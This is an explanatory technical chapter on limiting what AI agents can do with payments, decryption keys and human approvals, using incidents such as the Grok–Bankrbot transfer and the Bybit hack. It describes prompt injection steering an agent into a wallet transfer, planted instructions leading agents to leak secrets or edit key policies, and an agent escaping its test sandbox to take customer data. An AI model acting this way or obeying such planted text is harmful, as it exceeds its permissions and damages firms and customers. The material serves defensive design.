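A payment is easier to check than a patch, which someone has to read to understand. A payment is mostly a recipient, an amount and a currency, and simple rules can test all three. But if the agent pays in cryptocurrency, a mistake is also harder to undo.

When a cardholder disputes a purchase, the banks can take the money back from the seller, because they keep the accounts. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many independent computers, which accept any transfer signed with the right private key. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls such a key a bearer asset, because whoever has it controls the money. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, the sender can usually only ask the recipient to send the money back.

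Some cryptocurrency payments can be frozen or reversed after they are made. A stablecoin is a token that a company issues and keeps at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and some issuers can freeze it. When attackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in late October 2026, issuers and other firms froze about $3 billion of it, according to Yaffe-Bellany and Volz in *Cyber Heist*. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket users' funds stolen, again* reports that issuers froze only $318,000 of the $387.5 million stolen from Bitget, another exchange, because the thieves had swapped most of it for currencies that no company controls. The operators of Cronos, a small blockchain, rolled the whole ledger back to a point before a theft, which also erased everyone else's later transactions. No operator will do that to correct an ordinary mistake, such as an accounting firm's agent paying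 the wrong supplier.

### Two transfers that went wrong

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens worth about $450,000 when it was trying to give away about $300. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's operator, pashpashpash, describes giving the agent a wallet with $50,000 in it and telling it to have fun. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and put 5% of the supply in its wallet.

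The agent's session crashed, and a new session rebuilt its habits from old conversations but had no record of the tokens the agent already held. When someone on Twitter asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 of the token and checked its balance. It mistook all 52 million tokens for its purchase and sent them, though nobody had attacked it.

People often advise putting no more into an agent's wallet than you can afford to lose. That advice failed here because strangers could add funds to the wallet, and the agent gave away nine times what its operator had put in. A $500 limit per transfer would have stopped the gift if the software had valued the tokens correctly.

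In the other case, an attacker caused the transfer. On 4 May 2026, a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, sent 3 billion tokens worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Grok translated a coded message into plain English in a public reply. Bankrbot, a payment agent that watched public posts for commands, treated the reply as an order and made the transfer, without anyone stealing a key. Someone has since deleted the original message, so its exact wording is unconfirmed.

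The founder of Bankr, the company behind the payment agent, said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that only Grok's X account controlled it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that about 80% of the money has been returned. Grok replies publicly to people who ask it questions, so accepting its posts as payment orders gave anyone who could steer a reply some control of the wallet. A short list of approved recipients would have stopped this transfer even if no software had recognised the attack.

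### Checking a transfer before signing it

IPTF, an Ethereum project that writes design guides for financial institutions, puts a policy engine between the request and the key. This is a program that compares each transfer with the owner's rules and rejects those that break them. Suppose the accounting firm lets an agent pay its freelance testers in a dollar stablecoin. Its rules might be:

| Check | The firm's rule | What the rule would stop |
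|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Only addresses on a list that the agent cannot edit | Paying a stranger who emailed an invoice |
| Amount | At most $500 per transfer | Paying $4,000 for a $400 job |
| Asset | One named stablecoin | Giving away a token that someone else put in the wallet |
| Contract function | Ordinary transfers only | Letting another party withdraw money later |
| Time window | Working hours on weekdays | Emptying the wallet on a Sunday night |
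| Running total | At most $2,000 in any 24 hours | Sending many small payments in a row |

The amount rule is weak without the running total. An agent that can send $499 as often as it likes can move

100 × $499 = $49,900

without ever breaking the $500 limit. With the daily cap, the service signs four of these transfers, for a total of $1,996, and refuses the fifth, which would bring the total to $2,495. Moving the whole $49,900 would then take 25 working days. The cap limits each day's loss but not the final one, which depends on how soon somebody notices. If nobody looked at the account for 20 working days, the firm could still lose $40,000.

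The service has to add each request it approves to the running total before checking the next one. If the total stands at $1,600 and two $400 requests arrive together, a service that checks both before recording either will sign both and reach $2,400. The service should also count a transfer when it signs it, not when the payment appears on the blockchain. Otherwise, an agent could collect signatures and use them all later. The Binance attackers used dozens of authorisations signed in advance to take over one wallet, according to an analysis in Computer Crime Research Center's *Binance Hit by Record $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

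The contract function needs its own rule because a signature can do more than send money. Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain, and one common function lets another party withdraw tokens later. Signing it transfers no tokens immediately, so a limit on the amount sent would not block it. Thieves used old permissions of this kind to take about $1.78 million in one currency from users of Magic Eden, a marketplace for digital collectibles. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great, the permissions belonged to a payment system that Magic Eden had stopped using in late 2024.

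None of the six rules checks whether the firm owes the money. A misled agent could still pay $480 to an approved tester who has done no work, though the firm would know whom to ask for a refund.

The rules also don't limit payments if the agent, or anyone else, can get the key. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) found that uAgents, Fetch.AI's kit for building agents, saves the agent's identity and wallet keys unencrypted in a file. The kit also saves a different wallet key from the one it has just started using, so after a restart the agent can no longer reach money sent to its first address.

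*Web3 Companion* (2026), by the security company BlockSec, describes a wallet that treats its own agent as untrusted and keeps the keys in a separate process. Four checks protect the keys: a simulation of what the transaction would do, a check on the other party, fixed limits, and a passkey (a login key that normally stays on the user's device). BlockSec argues that these checks contain the damage even if an attacker fully controls the agent. The fixed limits do so by design, as long as the agent cannot change them.

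The security company Blockaid estimates that stolen private keys caused nearly 75% of losses from cryptocurrency exploits in the first half of 2026, according to The Block's *Coldcard bitcoin exploit exposes crypto's 'original sin' of private keys* (2026). The Binance theft may change that share for the full year. Binance says it has seen no evidence that private keys leaked, and its initial investigation found that the intruder submitted withdrawals through one of the exchange's own services. It has promised a technical report, which should explain why its systems produced valid signatures for those withdrawals.

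### Splitting the key

Threshold signing gives several parties a share of a private key each, so that no machine ever holds the whole key. A straight line shows how shares can work. Let the secret be 7, draw the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give each of three parties one point on it:

(1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16)

Any two points determine the line, and its value at *x* = 0 is the secret, 7. A single point fits some line for every possible secret, so a thief who steals one share learns nothing about the secret. Real schemes use much larger numbers, and they replace the line with a curve when more than two parties have to agree. Each party uses its own share to compute part of a signature, so the shares are never pooled. The parts combine into an ordinary signature that any blockchain that uses that signature type will accept.

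If the accounting firm split its key among three servers and required two to sign, a thief who broke into one server could not pay anyone. But if a planted invoice led the agent to request $480 for a tester who had done no work, all three servers would approve the payment because they apply the same six rules. Adding a fourth server with those rules would not help. The firm would do better to give one server different information, such as a list of completed jobs, and require that server's share of the key for every signature.

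IPTF's own design has a related weakness. It splits the key between several machines, but a single policy engine decides what reaches them. IPTF warns that a compromised or misconfigured engine can release signatures that break the owner's rules, and recommends adding offline approval for large sums.

The signing parties also cannot apply rules to transaction details they cannot read. Quentin's *Eight Bytes to Burn a Bridge* describes a fault that the security company Zellic found in March 2026 in Relay Protocol, a payment service that accepts bitcoin deposits. Relay's threshold signers received only a digest of each transaction, and the digest did not cover the deposit's size. An outsider could have obtained a valid signature on a transaction that spent almost the entire deposit on network fees. Relay fixed this by including the deposit's size in the signed data, so the Bitcoin network rejects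 a false figure.

Even the protection against theft depends on sound software. In May 2026, THORChain, a network for swapping cryptocurrencies, lost about $10.7 million from one of its five vaults (THORChain, 2026). Its threshold scheme requires 12 of 18 signers, according to a later THORChain report. An attacker who had joined the network two days earlier exploited a flaw in the signing method and rebuilt the vault's full key. THORChain traced the flaw to three faults that each seemed minor.

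THORChain's machines normally simulate a payment before signing it and reject it if it would leave the vault short. The attacker bypassed the machines by signing with the rebuilt key, so this check never ran. Another check, which compares expected balances with real ones, detected the loss within minutes, but the money was already gone.

### Limits that the blockchain enforces

A limit can also be built into the account. OpenZeppelin's *The Notorious Bug Digest #9* describes accounts that are smart contracts with their own rules. A company's main account might require three of five signers and have a daily spending cap, while a separate rule gives a single key narrower rights. The network rejects a transfer that breaks the rules, even if the signature is valid.

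Another option is to keep the whole key in an enclave, an area of a processor with memory that other programs on the computer cannot read. Attestation can show which signing program is running there.

| | Threshold signing | Key in an enclave | Limit on the blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief gets from one machine | One share, which is useless alone | Nothing, unless the enclave leaks | A key that works only within the limit |
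| What a thief with the full key can do | Empty the wallet | Empty the wallet | Spend up to the limit until the owner removes the key |
| A bad transfer within the rules | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through |
| Main drawback | Slower, and stops if too few parties respond | The owner has to trust the hardware | Needs a blockchain with programmable accounts |

A firm can combine these designs. IPTF suggests keeping each share of a threshold key in an enclave or HSM. The accounting firm could enforce the $2,000 daily cap on the blockchain and leave the more detailed rules to its signing service, where it can change them more easily. If someone stole the agent's key, the firm would lose at most $2,000 a day.

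Payment limits in an account's program work only if changing them is harder than spending the money. An attacker who can replace the program can remove every limit in it, and thieves did this to the exchange Bybit.

### What the Bybit signers saw

On 21 February 2025, Bybit lost about $1.5 billion from a wallet whose transfers needed approval from several human signers. The signers, who included the chief executive, Ben Zhou, thought they were approving a routine transfer from a cold wallet, which keeps its keys offline, to one connected to the internet.

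Bybit's signers were using the website of Safe{Wallet}, a service for managing shared wallets. Attackers had taken over a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and changed the site's code. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the site worked normally except when Bybit was about to make a transaction. It then showed the signers the transfer they expected. Their hardware signing devices received a different transaction, which replaced the wallet's program with the attackers' version, according to BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026). Once the signers approved it, the attackers controlled the wallet and emptied it.

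Investigators at the security company Sygnia found that new versions of the website's scripts appeared two minutes after the malicious transaction, according to Cybersecurity Help's *$1.5B Bybit heist linked to a compromised developer machine within Safe{Wallet} infrastructure*. They found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems. Safe's statement, quoted in Yellow's *Safe Wallet Acknowledges Its Security Breach Played Role in $1.5bn Bybit Hack*, confirms that the attack came through a developer's machine and says that outside reviewers found no vulnerability in its smart contracts or source code. The reviewers may well be right, but the signers depended on the code the website was actually running.

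Requiring several signers added little protection because they all trusted the same website. A policy engine that read the transaction itself, rather than what the screen showed, could have refused it because it replaced the wallet's program, which an ordinary transfer does not do. A payload commitment would have helped only if software independent of the website had computed it. Replacing a signer with an AI agent would not have solved the problem if the agent had relied on the same website.

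A similar attack succeeded in June 2026 against Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. ThaiCERT's *Polymarket to Fully Reimburse Users After Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that attackers added malicious code through an outside supplier, and users then lost about $3 million by approving fraudulent transactions on the official website.

### Signed payment mandates

For ordinary shopping, companies are developing signed mandates, which record what a user has allowed an agent to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. The seller signs the checkout *C*, which lists the goods and the price. The protocol then ties both mandates to the checkout's digest *H*(*C*), so an agent cannot use approval for one checkout to pay for another.

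If the user is present, they see and approve the final checkout. Otherwise, they sign an open mandate in advance that limits what the agent may buy and names the agent's public key. Suppose a user allows up to $300 for a printer. The agent finds one for $280 and signs a closed mandate for that exact checkout with its own key. The seller and the company that supplies the payment details each use ordinary code, not a language model, to check the parts of the mandate that concern them, and they refuse the purchase if the printer costs more than the limit, such as $320.

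The agent drafts the mandate, but the user has to approve it on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. A misled agent could propose a limit of $3,000, and the user would be protected only if the screen showed the limit accurately and they read it carefully.

An agent could also reuse a mandate, for example to buy a $280 printer from each of two sellers that don't know about each other. AP2 forbids an agent to present the same open mandate again unless it has received a rejection. But AP2 also treats the agent as a possible attacker, so an instruction to the agent is a poor safeguard. The company that supplies the payment details is better placed to prevent reuse, because it can keep its own running total.

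If a buyer disputes a payment, the mandates and signed receipts show what the user approved and what each company accepted. AP2 leaves the dispute process to others. It also works with payment methods that send money directly to the seller, where the records may prove that a payment was wrong without giving the buyer a way to reverse it.

Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was giving the protocol (AP2) to the alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as a starting point for payment specifications. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, which PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* describes as a tamper-proof log of the agent actions a user has authorised.

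## When should a service release a key or decrypt data for an agent?

A service can cap an agent's spending because each payment has an amount, but a decryption request has no amount to cap. The few bytes returned might be the password to an empty test database or a key that decrypts every customer record the firm holds, and the request may not show which. How much one approval exposes depends largely on how the firm encrypted its data.

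### Envelope encryption

Sending a whole database to a key-management service for decryption would be slow, so firms usually work with two keys. In envelope encryption, a data key encrypts the data, and a master key that stays inside the key-management service encrypts the data key. Write *m* for the data, *D* for the data key and *M* for the master key:

*c* = Encrypt(*D*, *m*)

*w* = Encrypt(*M*, *D*)

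The firm deletes the readable copy of *D* and stores *c* and *w* together, as in the documentation of Anjuna, which sells software for running programs in enclaves. To read the data later, a program sends *w* to the service. If the program has permission, the service returns *D*, and the program uses it to decrypt *c*. A thief who copies the stored file can't read either part.

The service sees *w* but never *c*, so it doesn't know what the key opens. A signing service that receives only a digest has the same problem. If the accounting firm used one master key for both its test and its production secrets, requests for the two would look alike. It could use separate master keys, or it could tie a label to each data key when encrypting it:

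*w* = Encrypt(*M*, *D*, "test database password")

Many encryption methods can bind a label to the data they encrypt. The label is not secret, but decryption fails if the request gives a different one, so an agent can't pass off the production key as the test key. The service can then apply its rules to the label.

The firm also has to decide how much each data key covers. Suppose its configuration file holds 40 secrets. If one data key encrypts the whole file, a single approval lets an agent read all 40. If each secret has its own data key, an agent that needs all of them must get 40 approvals, and a limit of two an hour would make it wait about 19 hours for the last two. The coding assistant that sent its project's whole secrets file to an outside AI service ten times needed only one token from that file.

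### Key, item or result

The service can hand over the data key, decrypt one item and return it, or keep the secret and do the work itself.

| | Release the data key | Decrypt one item | Do the task inside the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent gets | Everything under that key, with no further requests | One readable secret or record | Only the result |
| What the service can still refuse | Nothing under that key | The next item | The next operation |
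| Repair after a leak | Encrypt everything again under a new key, and treat the old contents as exposed | Change that one secret | None, unless the result contained the secret |
| Main cost | Little | A request for every item | The firm has to build and maintain each operation |

The last option fits the test database password best. A small proxy holds the password, connects to the test database and passes the agent's queries through, much as a credential broker adds an API key to a call. The agent can run its tests without the password because it only needs access to the database.

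If the firm gave the password to the test program instead, the agent could still get it, even though the password would also stay out of the agent's instructions. The agent writes the tests, and a test can print any value that the program running it can read.

Releasing a data key makes sense when a program has to decrypt a lot of data. If a program had to search a million separately encrypted records and each request took 10 milliseconds, the requests alone would take nearly three hours. With the data key, the program could decrypt the records locally. The service could then no longer control what happened to any of those records, so it must reliably identify the program before releasing the key.

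### Attested key release

A password or a cloud account shows that the requester holds a credential, which can be copied. Attestation lets the service check the software making the request instead. AWS supports attestation for Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments that run alongside an ordinary virtual machine, and for whole virtual machines through NitroTPM.

The firm prepares by packaging its program as an image and measuring it, which means computing a digest of the contents. It writes that digest into the policy of the master key. The sample policy in AWS's *Amazon KMS condition keys for Amazon Nitro Enclaves* lets one named role decrypt, and only if the digest of the requesting image matches. When the program needs its data key, the exchange runs like this:

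1. The enclave creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in its own memory.
2. It obtains an attestation document, which the AWS platform signs. The document contains the measurements of the running image and the enclave's public key.
3. It sends this document to the key-management service together with *w*.
4. The service verifies that the document came from a genuine enclave and compares the measurements with the key's policy.
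5. If they match, the service decrypts *w* to get *D*, and encrypts *D* again under the enclave's public key.
6. The enclave decrypts the reply with its private key and can now read the data.

Engineers call the enclave the attester, the party that checks its evidence the verifier, and the party that acts on the result the relying party. In AWS, the key-management service is both verifier and relying party. A request without a valid attestation document does not satisfy the condition for access, so the service denies it.

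The fifth step protects the key on its way back to the enclave. The enclave depends on the surrounding virtual machine to carry its messages, and an attacker may control that machine. As AWS explains, the service returns encrypted data, so the machine can't use the reply even if it copies it.

Anjuna says attestation prevents an attacker from exploiting the virtual machine, the cloud role it runs under, or the keys that protect the connection. That is right for an attacker who only uses a stolen role to request decryption, but too strong if the role can also edit the key's policy, because the attacker could delete the attestation condition first. The condition is also easy to leave incomplete. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud settings for faults, requires it on every policy statement that allows decryption with an enclave's key, and warns that without it a compromised host machine with decrypt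 permission can use the key.

The strictest measurement to check is the digest of the image, but it changes with every update, so the firm has to edit the policy each time. Anjuna describes two other measurements. One identifies the particular virtual machine that hosts the enclave. The other identifies the certificate that signed the image, so the policy still works after an update. Checking the certificate is risky if the firm's agent can request signatures, because anybody who gets a bad image signed with that certificate also gets the data key.

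### A genuine agent with bad instructions

Suppose the accounting firm runs its whole coding agent in an enclave and releases the configuration secrets only to that agent's image. When the agent starts, the service checks the image's digest. The agent then reads the customer's bug report, which contains a planted instruction to collect passwords. The digest covers the program but not what it has read since it started, so the digest stays the same and the service still approves the agent's next request.

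Claude Code's GitHub integration, in which Microsoft found the weakness described earlier, is a genuine product and would also have passed an attestation check. Microsoft says the pattern spans several vendors, so choosing another product might not have avoided it.

There is a second gap if the model runs on another company's servers, as most commercial models do. The agent's program has to send text to the model to get a decision. If that text includes the decrypted password, the password leaves the enclave for computers that the attestation document doesn't cover.

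Attestation is more useful for the database proxy than for the agent. The proxy is a short program with no language model. Its code determines what it does with a password, so a firm that knows which code is running knows most of what it needs to. An agent's behaviour depends on what it has read as well as on its code. The firm should put the proxy in the enclave, have the service release the password only to the proxy, and leave the agent outside to send queries.

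### Limits on the test database password

The firm still has to decide when the proxy may have the password and what the agent may do through it. It can limit the item, purpose, rate and destination.

The simplest condition to set is which item can be requested. The proxy may request only the data key labelled "test database password". The firm can also store a decoy, such as a made-up payroll password that no task requires. Any request for the decoy is a reliable sign that something is wrong, such as an attacker having got in or an agent reading everything it can find.

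The service has to establish the agent's purpose from a record that the agent can't write. It can look up the bug named in the session's identity and check that a developer assigned it and that it is still open. An agent that is misled while working on an open bug would still pass this check, as it would at a credential broker.

If the proxy requests the password once per session and then runs thousands of queries with it, a rate limit on decryptions counts only one event. The firm should therefore also cap the number of queries and, above all, the number of rows they return. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports an incident investigated by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Attackers had obtained a token with no rate limit and no restriction on the addresses that could use it. Investigators saw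 about 400 requests to dump databases within an hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any of them returned data. A limit of one dump a day would have blocked all but one of these requests, but a single successful dump can contain the whole database, so the cap on rows matters more.

An agent can also extract data in bulk by accident. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes how a researcher's agent escaped its test environment and took customer data from an internal sales application at WorkOS, a developer tools company. The application accepted a predictable credential meant for local development. Nothing limited how much data a caller could extract, and WorkOS's monitoring did not flag the activity. The researcher deleted the data and came forward.

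Destination matters for both the password and the query results. The password should go only to the proxy, and the proxy should connect only to the test database's address. The proxy then returns the query results to the agent, which may be able to send them anywhere. If the database holds copies of real customers' accounts, the firm would also have to restrict the agent's outgoing connections, or have the proxy return only whether each test passed. Replacing the real records with invented ones would be easier than either.

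### Five minutes from search to vault

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a framework in which AI agents carry out security attacks, to search GitHub for other people's leaked application secrets. An application secret works like a password for a program. With a valid one, the agents could sign in to the owner's cloud systems as that application and do whatever it had permission to do.

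Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), in which GitGuardian presents its own research, describes an agent that was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for keys and passwords, five minutes after it began its search. When a batch of its requests failed, the agent corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later, so a person alerted by the failures would have had less than half a minute to react.

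Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) says that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. The GitGuardian article attributes the case to ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed it to agentic tools in general. Which tool was used doesn't matter to a firm setting release conditions.

The five minutes are counted from the start of the search, and the secret may have been public for much longer. The case therefore does not establish what the headline about revoking secrets suggests, that attackers now find them within minutes of a leak. Old leaks are a large part of the problem. GitGuardian's article reports that more than 64% of the secrets it confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Deleting a secret from the current code doesn't help, because the repository's history keeps it. In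 a controlled test, an agent recovered eight of nine planted secrets in every run in which it investigated, including one that the next change had removed.

Once the agent had a valid secret, its sign-in looked like a normal application sign-in, and defences that watch for failed logins had nothing to detect. A release condition could have helped only if it tested something besides the secret.

| Condition | Likely effect on this intrusion | What would still get through |
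|---|---|---|
| The application proves its identity through the platform it runs on, with no stored secret | There is no secret on GitHub to find | An attacker who controls the application's own machine |
| Requests must come from the owner's network | Refuses an agent running elsewhere | An attacker already inside the network |
| Keys go only to attested software | Refuses an agent that cannot produce the right measurements | A genuine program that an attacker has misled |
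| The application can read only the secrets it uses | Limits the theft to those secrets | The secrets it uses |
| A cap on secrets read per hour | Slows the theft | The first few secrets |
| Application secrets expire within days | Defeats the search if the leak is old | A fresh leak |

The first row is the best remedy where available, because it removes the credential that leaked. Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends this approach, which it calls managed identities, for services that support it. The cap is the weakest of the six remedies, because one stolen administrator's password may be worth more than the rest of the vault.

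Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that from 28 October a single internet address signed in to several organisations' systems with valid application credentials. Help Net Security notes that blocking that address won't achieve much, because the agents keep changing the traits that identify them. Releasing keys only to a list of permitted addresses avoids this problem, since the attacker would need to connect from one of them.

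How much protection each condition in the table gives depends on who can change it. In May 2026, Microsoft described an earlier intrusion in which a group it calls Storm-2949 used legitimate cloud management features. Microsoft did not attribute the intrusion to an AI agent. @IT's *攻撃者はEntra IDから本番Azureへどう到達した* (2026) explains that the attackers took over an account with owner's rights on a Key Vault, changed the vault's access settings, and then read its database credentials. They also rewrote a database's firewall rules to let themselves in, and later deleted the new rules to hide what they had done.

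The accounting firm should therefore not let any identity that can request a decryption also edit the conditions for it. This is easy to get wrong with a coding agent, because many firms keep their cloud settings as text files in a code repository. If the key's policy is in the repository where the agent proposes bug fixes, a misled agent could add one line to the policy in a pull request that fixes invoice rounding, and the programmer reviewing the fix might well approve both changes.

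## When must a person approve, and what does the approval cover?

Several of the gates described so far pass their hardest cases to a person. The signing service prompts a person for confirmation when nobody has registered a digest, and npm's queue holds a package until a maintainer releases it. Approval protects the firm only if the person can judge the request and the operation that runs is the one they approved.

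### Sorting requests into tiers

Hartman's broker design has three tiers.

| Tier | Requests | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Low-risk, authorised in advance and usual for this agent | The broker approves in under 10 milliseconds |
| Human approval | Moderate risk, or unusual for this agent | A person gets a notification. If nobody answers in time (five minutes by default), the broker refuses |
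| Strong authentication | High-risk, destructive or administrative | The agent waits while a person approves and proves their identity with a security key or passkey |

The top tier makes it much harder for an attacker to pose as the approver, but an approver with a security key can still approve a file without reading it.

Hartman sends each request to the agent's owner or the responsible team, because they know what the agent is for. If they don't answer, the request can go to a manager or, after hours, to whoever is on call. An on-call engineer may know nothing about the accounting firm's patch, so if the release can wait, the firm should let the request expire and ask the developer in the morning.

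Hartman does not define "moderate risk". AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is more specific. It lets agents read data without approval, calls for one reviewer to approve low-risk changes, and sets stricter requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Its general test is whether a person's judgement could change the outcome. By that test, nobody needs to approve a token that only lets the agent propose code changes, because a reviewer would have no reason to refuse. Confirming a signature is also pointless when the screen shows only a digest, because the reviewer can't tell from it whether the file is good or bad.

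The rule about reading does not suit key release, because the firm can't undo a release. The firm should put requests to decrypt customer records in the top tier.

AWS also advises using fixed rules to sort requests by risk, because planted text could cause a language model to label a dangerous request as low-risk. A model can suggest a label if the rules then check it.

### How well people review requests

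Suppose the firm's agents make 200 requests a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each. That takes

200 × 30 = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes

a day. Many people avoid this work by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user's settings approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt told the user too little, for example by showing a command but not what it would do to their files.

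Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic figures reported by tianpan.co (2026). Anthropic links this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if that many were harmless. Measuring carelessness requires an experiment in which the researchers know which requests should be approved.

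Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval screens with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Each person used one screen and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In a typical unsafe case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoices, but the recipient and file name both looked fine.

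| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. The statement of the combined effect may also have helped. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with it, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Even with the best screen, people approved about one in four unsafe requests.

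Real reviewers could do better or worse than these volunteers. They would know their own work better than the volunteers knew the invented tasks, but they would also see far fewer unsafe requests and might stop expecting them. The sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so the study cannot show how carefully anyone reads the 150th request of the day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that software practitioners' monitoring varied with time pressure and fatigue, but it doesn't show how many more mistakes they make when tired.

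Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they catch problems. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents and found that their confidence stayed flat across tasks while their success at finding defects varied substantially. They inspected outputs and ran tests, but not the tests that would have exposed the hidden fault. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new screen helped people find errors faster and made them more confident without meaningfully improving their accuracy. A firm choosing an approval screen should therefore test whether reviewers using it catch planted bad requests, rather than ask them whether they like it.

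### Which remedies for fatigue work?

Hartman suggests limiting how many approval requests an agent can make, forcing a pause after a run of approvals, and occasionally testing reviewers. The draft gives no measurements for any of these, and the review experiments above did not test them.

A limit on requests would shorten the reviewer's day, but a misled agent could still do harm with a single approval. On a day with 200 requests, a five-minute pause after every ten approvals would add about 100 minutes to the firm's review time.

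Test requests look more promising because they would at least produce data. Hartman's version makes a harmless request look suspicious and checks whether the reviewer notices. But a handful of tests would prove little, because a reviewer who approves one suspicious request in four still has a 24% chance of refusing five in a row (0.75⁵).

Researchers have tested one other remedy, having people set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group allowed or denied each action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third group set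 a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

| | Person decides on every action | Model decides first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts about unrequested actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

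The people who set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Of the 7.1 prompts saved per person, five were saved because five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. The rules themselves saved only about two, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and so postponed most decisions.

It is unclear why this group approved more when prompted. Yan recruited some of the group later, without random assignment, and people who chose "never" did not see prompts for those actions. Some approvals were also reasonable. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call the user hadn't requested but might well have welcomed.

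Rules set in advance can still work if they determine whether a request is allowed. Two examples are "Never sign a file without a registered digest" and a payload commitment. AWS allows reviewers to approve a routine operation once for future use if they limit the approval to a specific command, set of values or resource and can withdraw it. It advises against approving every future operation of a given type, which would remove human oversight from all of them.

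The firm's best option is to require a person's approval for far fewer requests. Anthropic judged 0.8% of its customers' tool calls irreversible, and at that rate 200 requests would include one or two. If the firm could pick those out, a reviewer with 100 minutes a day could spend at least 50 minutes on each, and would have time to read the patch.

### What an approval must fix

A careful review is wasted if the agent can use the approval for something else. Course slides from UT Austin give a sample approval for publishing a make-up quiz. It lists the operation, the course, the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times and a digest of the questions. It also states that the quiz must still be unpublished and unattempted when it goes out.

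Suppose the accounting firm's developer approves sending an update to a small group of test customers. The approval should fix five things:

| Part | What the developer approved | What could happen if the approval left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Publish one update | The agent withdraws an older version instead |
| Target | The 12 customers in the test group | The update goes to everyone |
| Content | The digest of the finished program | A different program goes out |
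| Requester | The coding agent, in its session for this bug | Another agent uses the approval |
| Time | Once, before 5 p.m. today | The agent publishes next month, after someone has found a flaw |

The developer approves a release to 12 test customers at 2 p.m. Ten minutes later, the agent reads a message claiming that the test group no longer exists, and asks to publish the same file to all 3,000 customers. The action, content, requester and time all match the approval. A service that had recorded only "release approved" and the file's digest would send the update to everyone. A service that had also recorded the target would compare "12 test customers" with "all customers" and refuse, and the agent would have to request a new approval. This check works whether the message was an attack or an honest mistake.

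*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 fixed security advisories about approval failures in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had not covered, such as running an approved command on a different machine. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

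Even an exact record of the request may not be enough. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses the term "stale consent" for an approved call whose effect has changed, for example because a mailing-list name now expands to different people. If someone added every customer to the test group after 2 p.m., the group's name would still match the approved request. The approval should therefore list the 12 recipients.

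### What the approver sees

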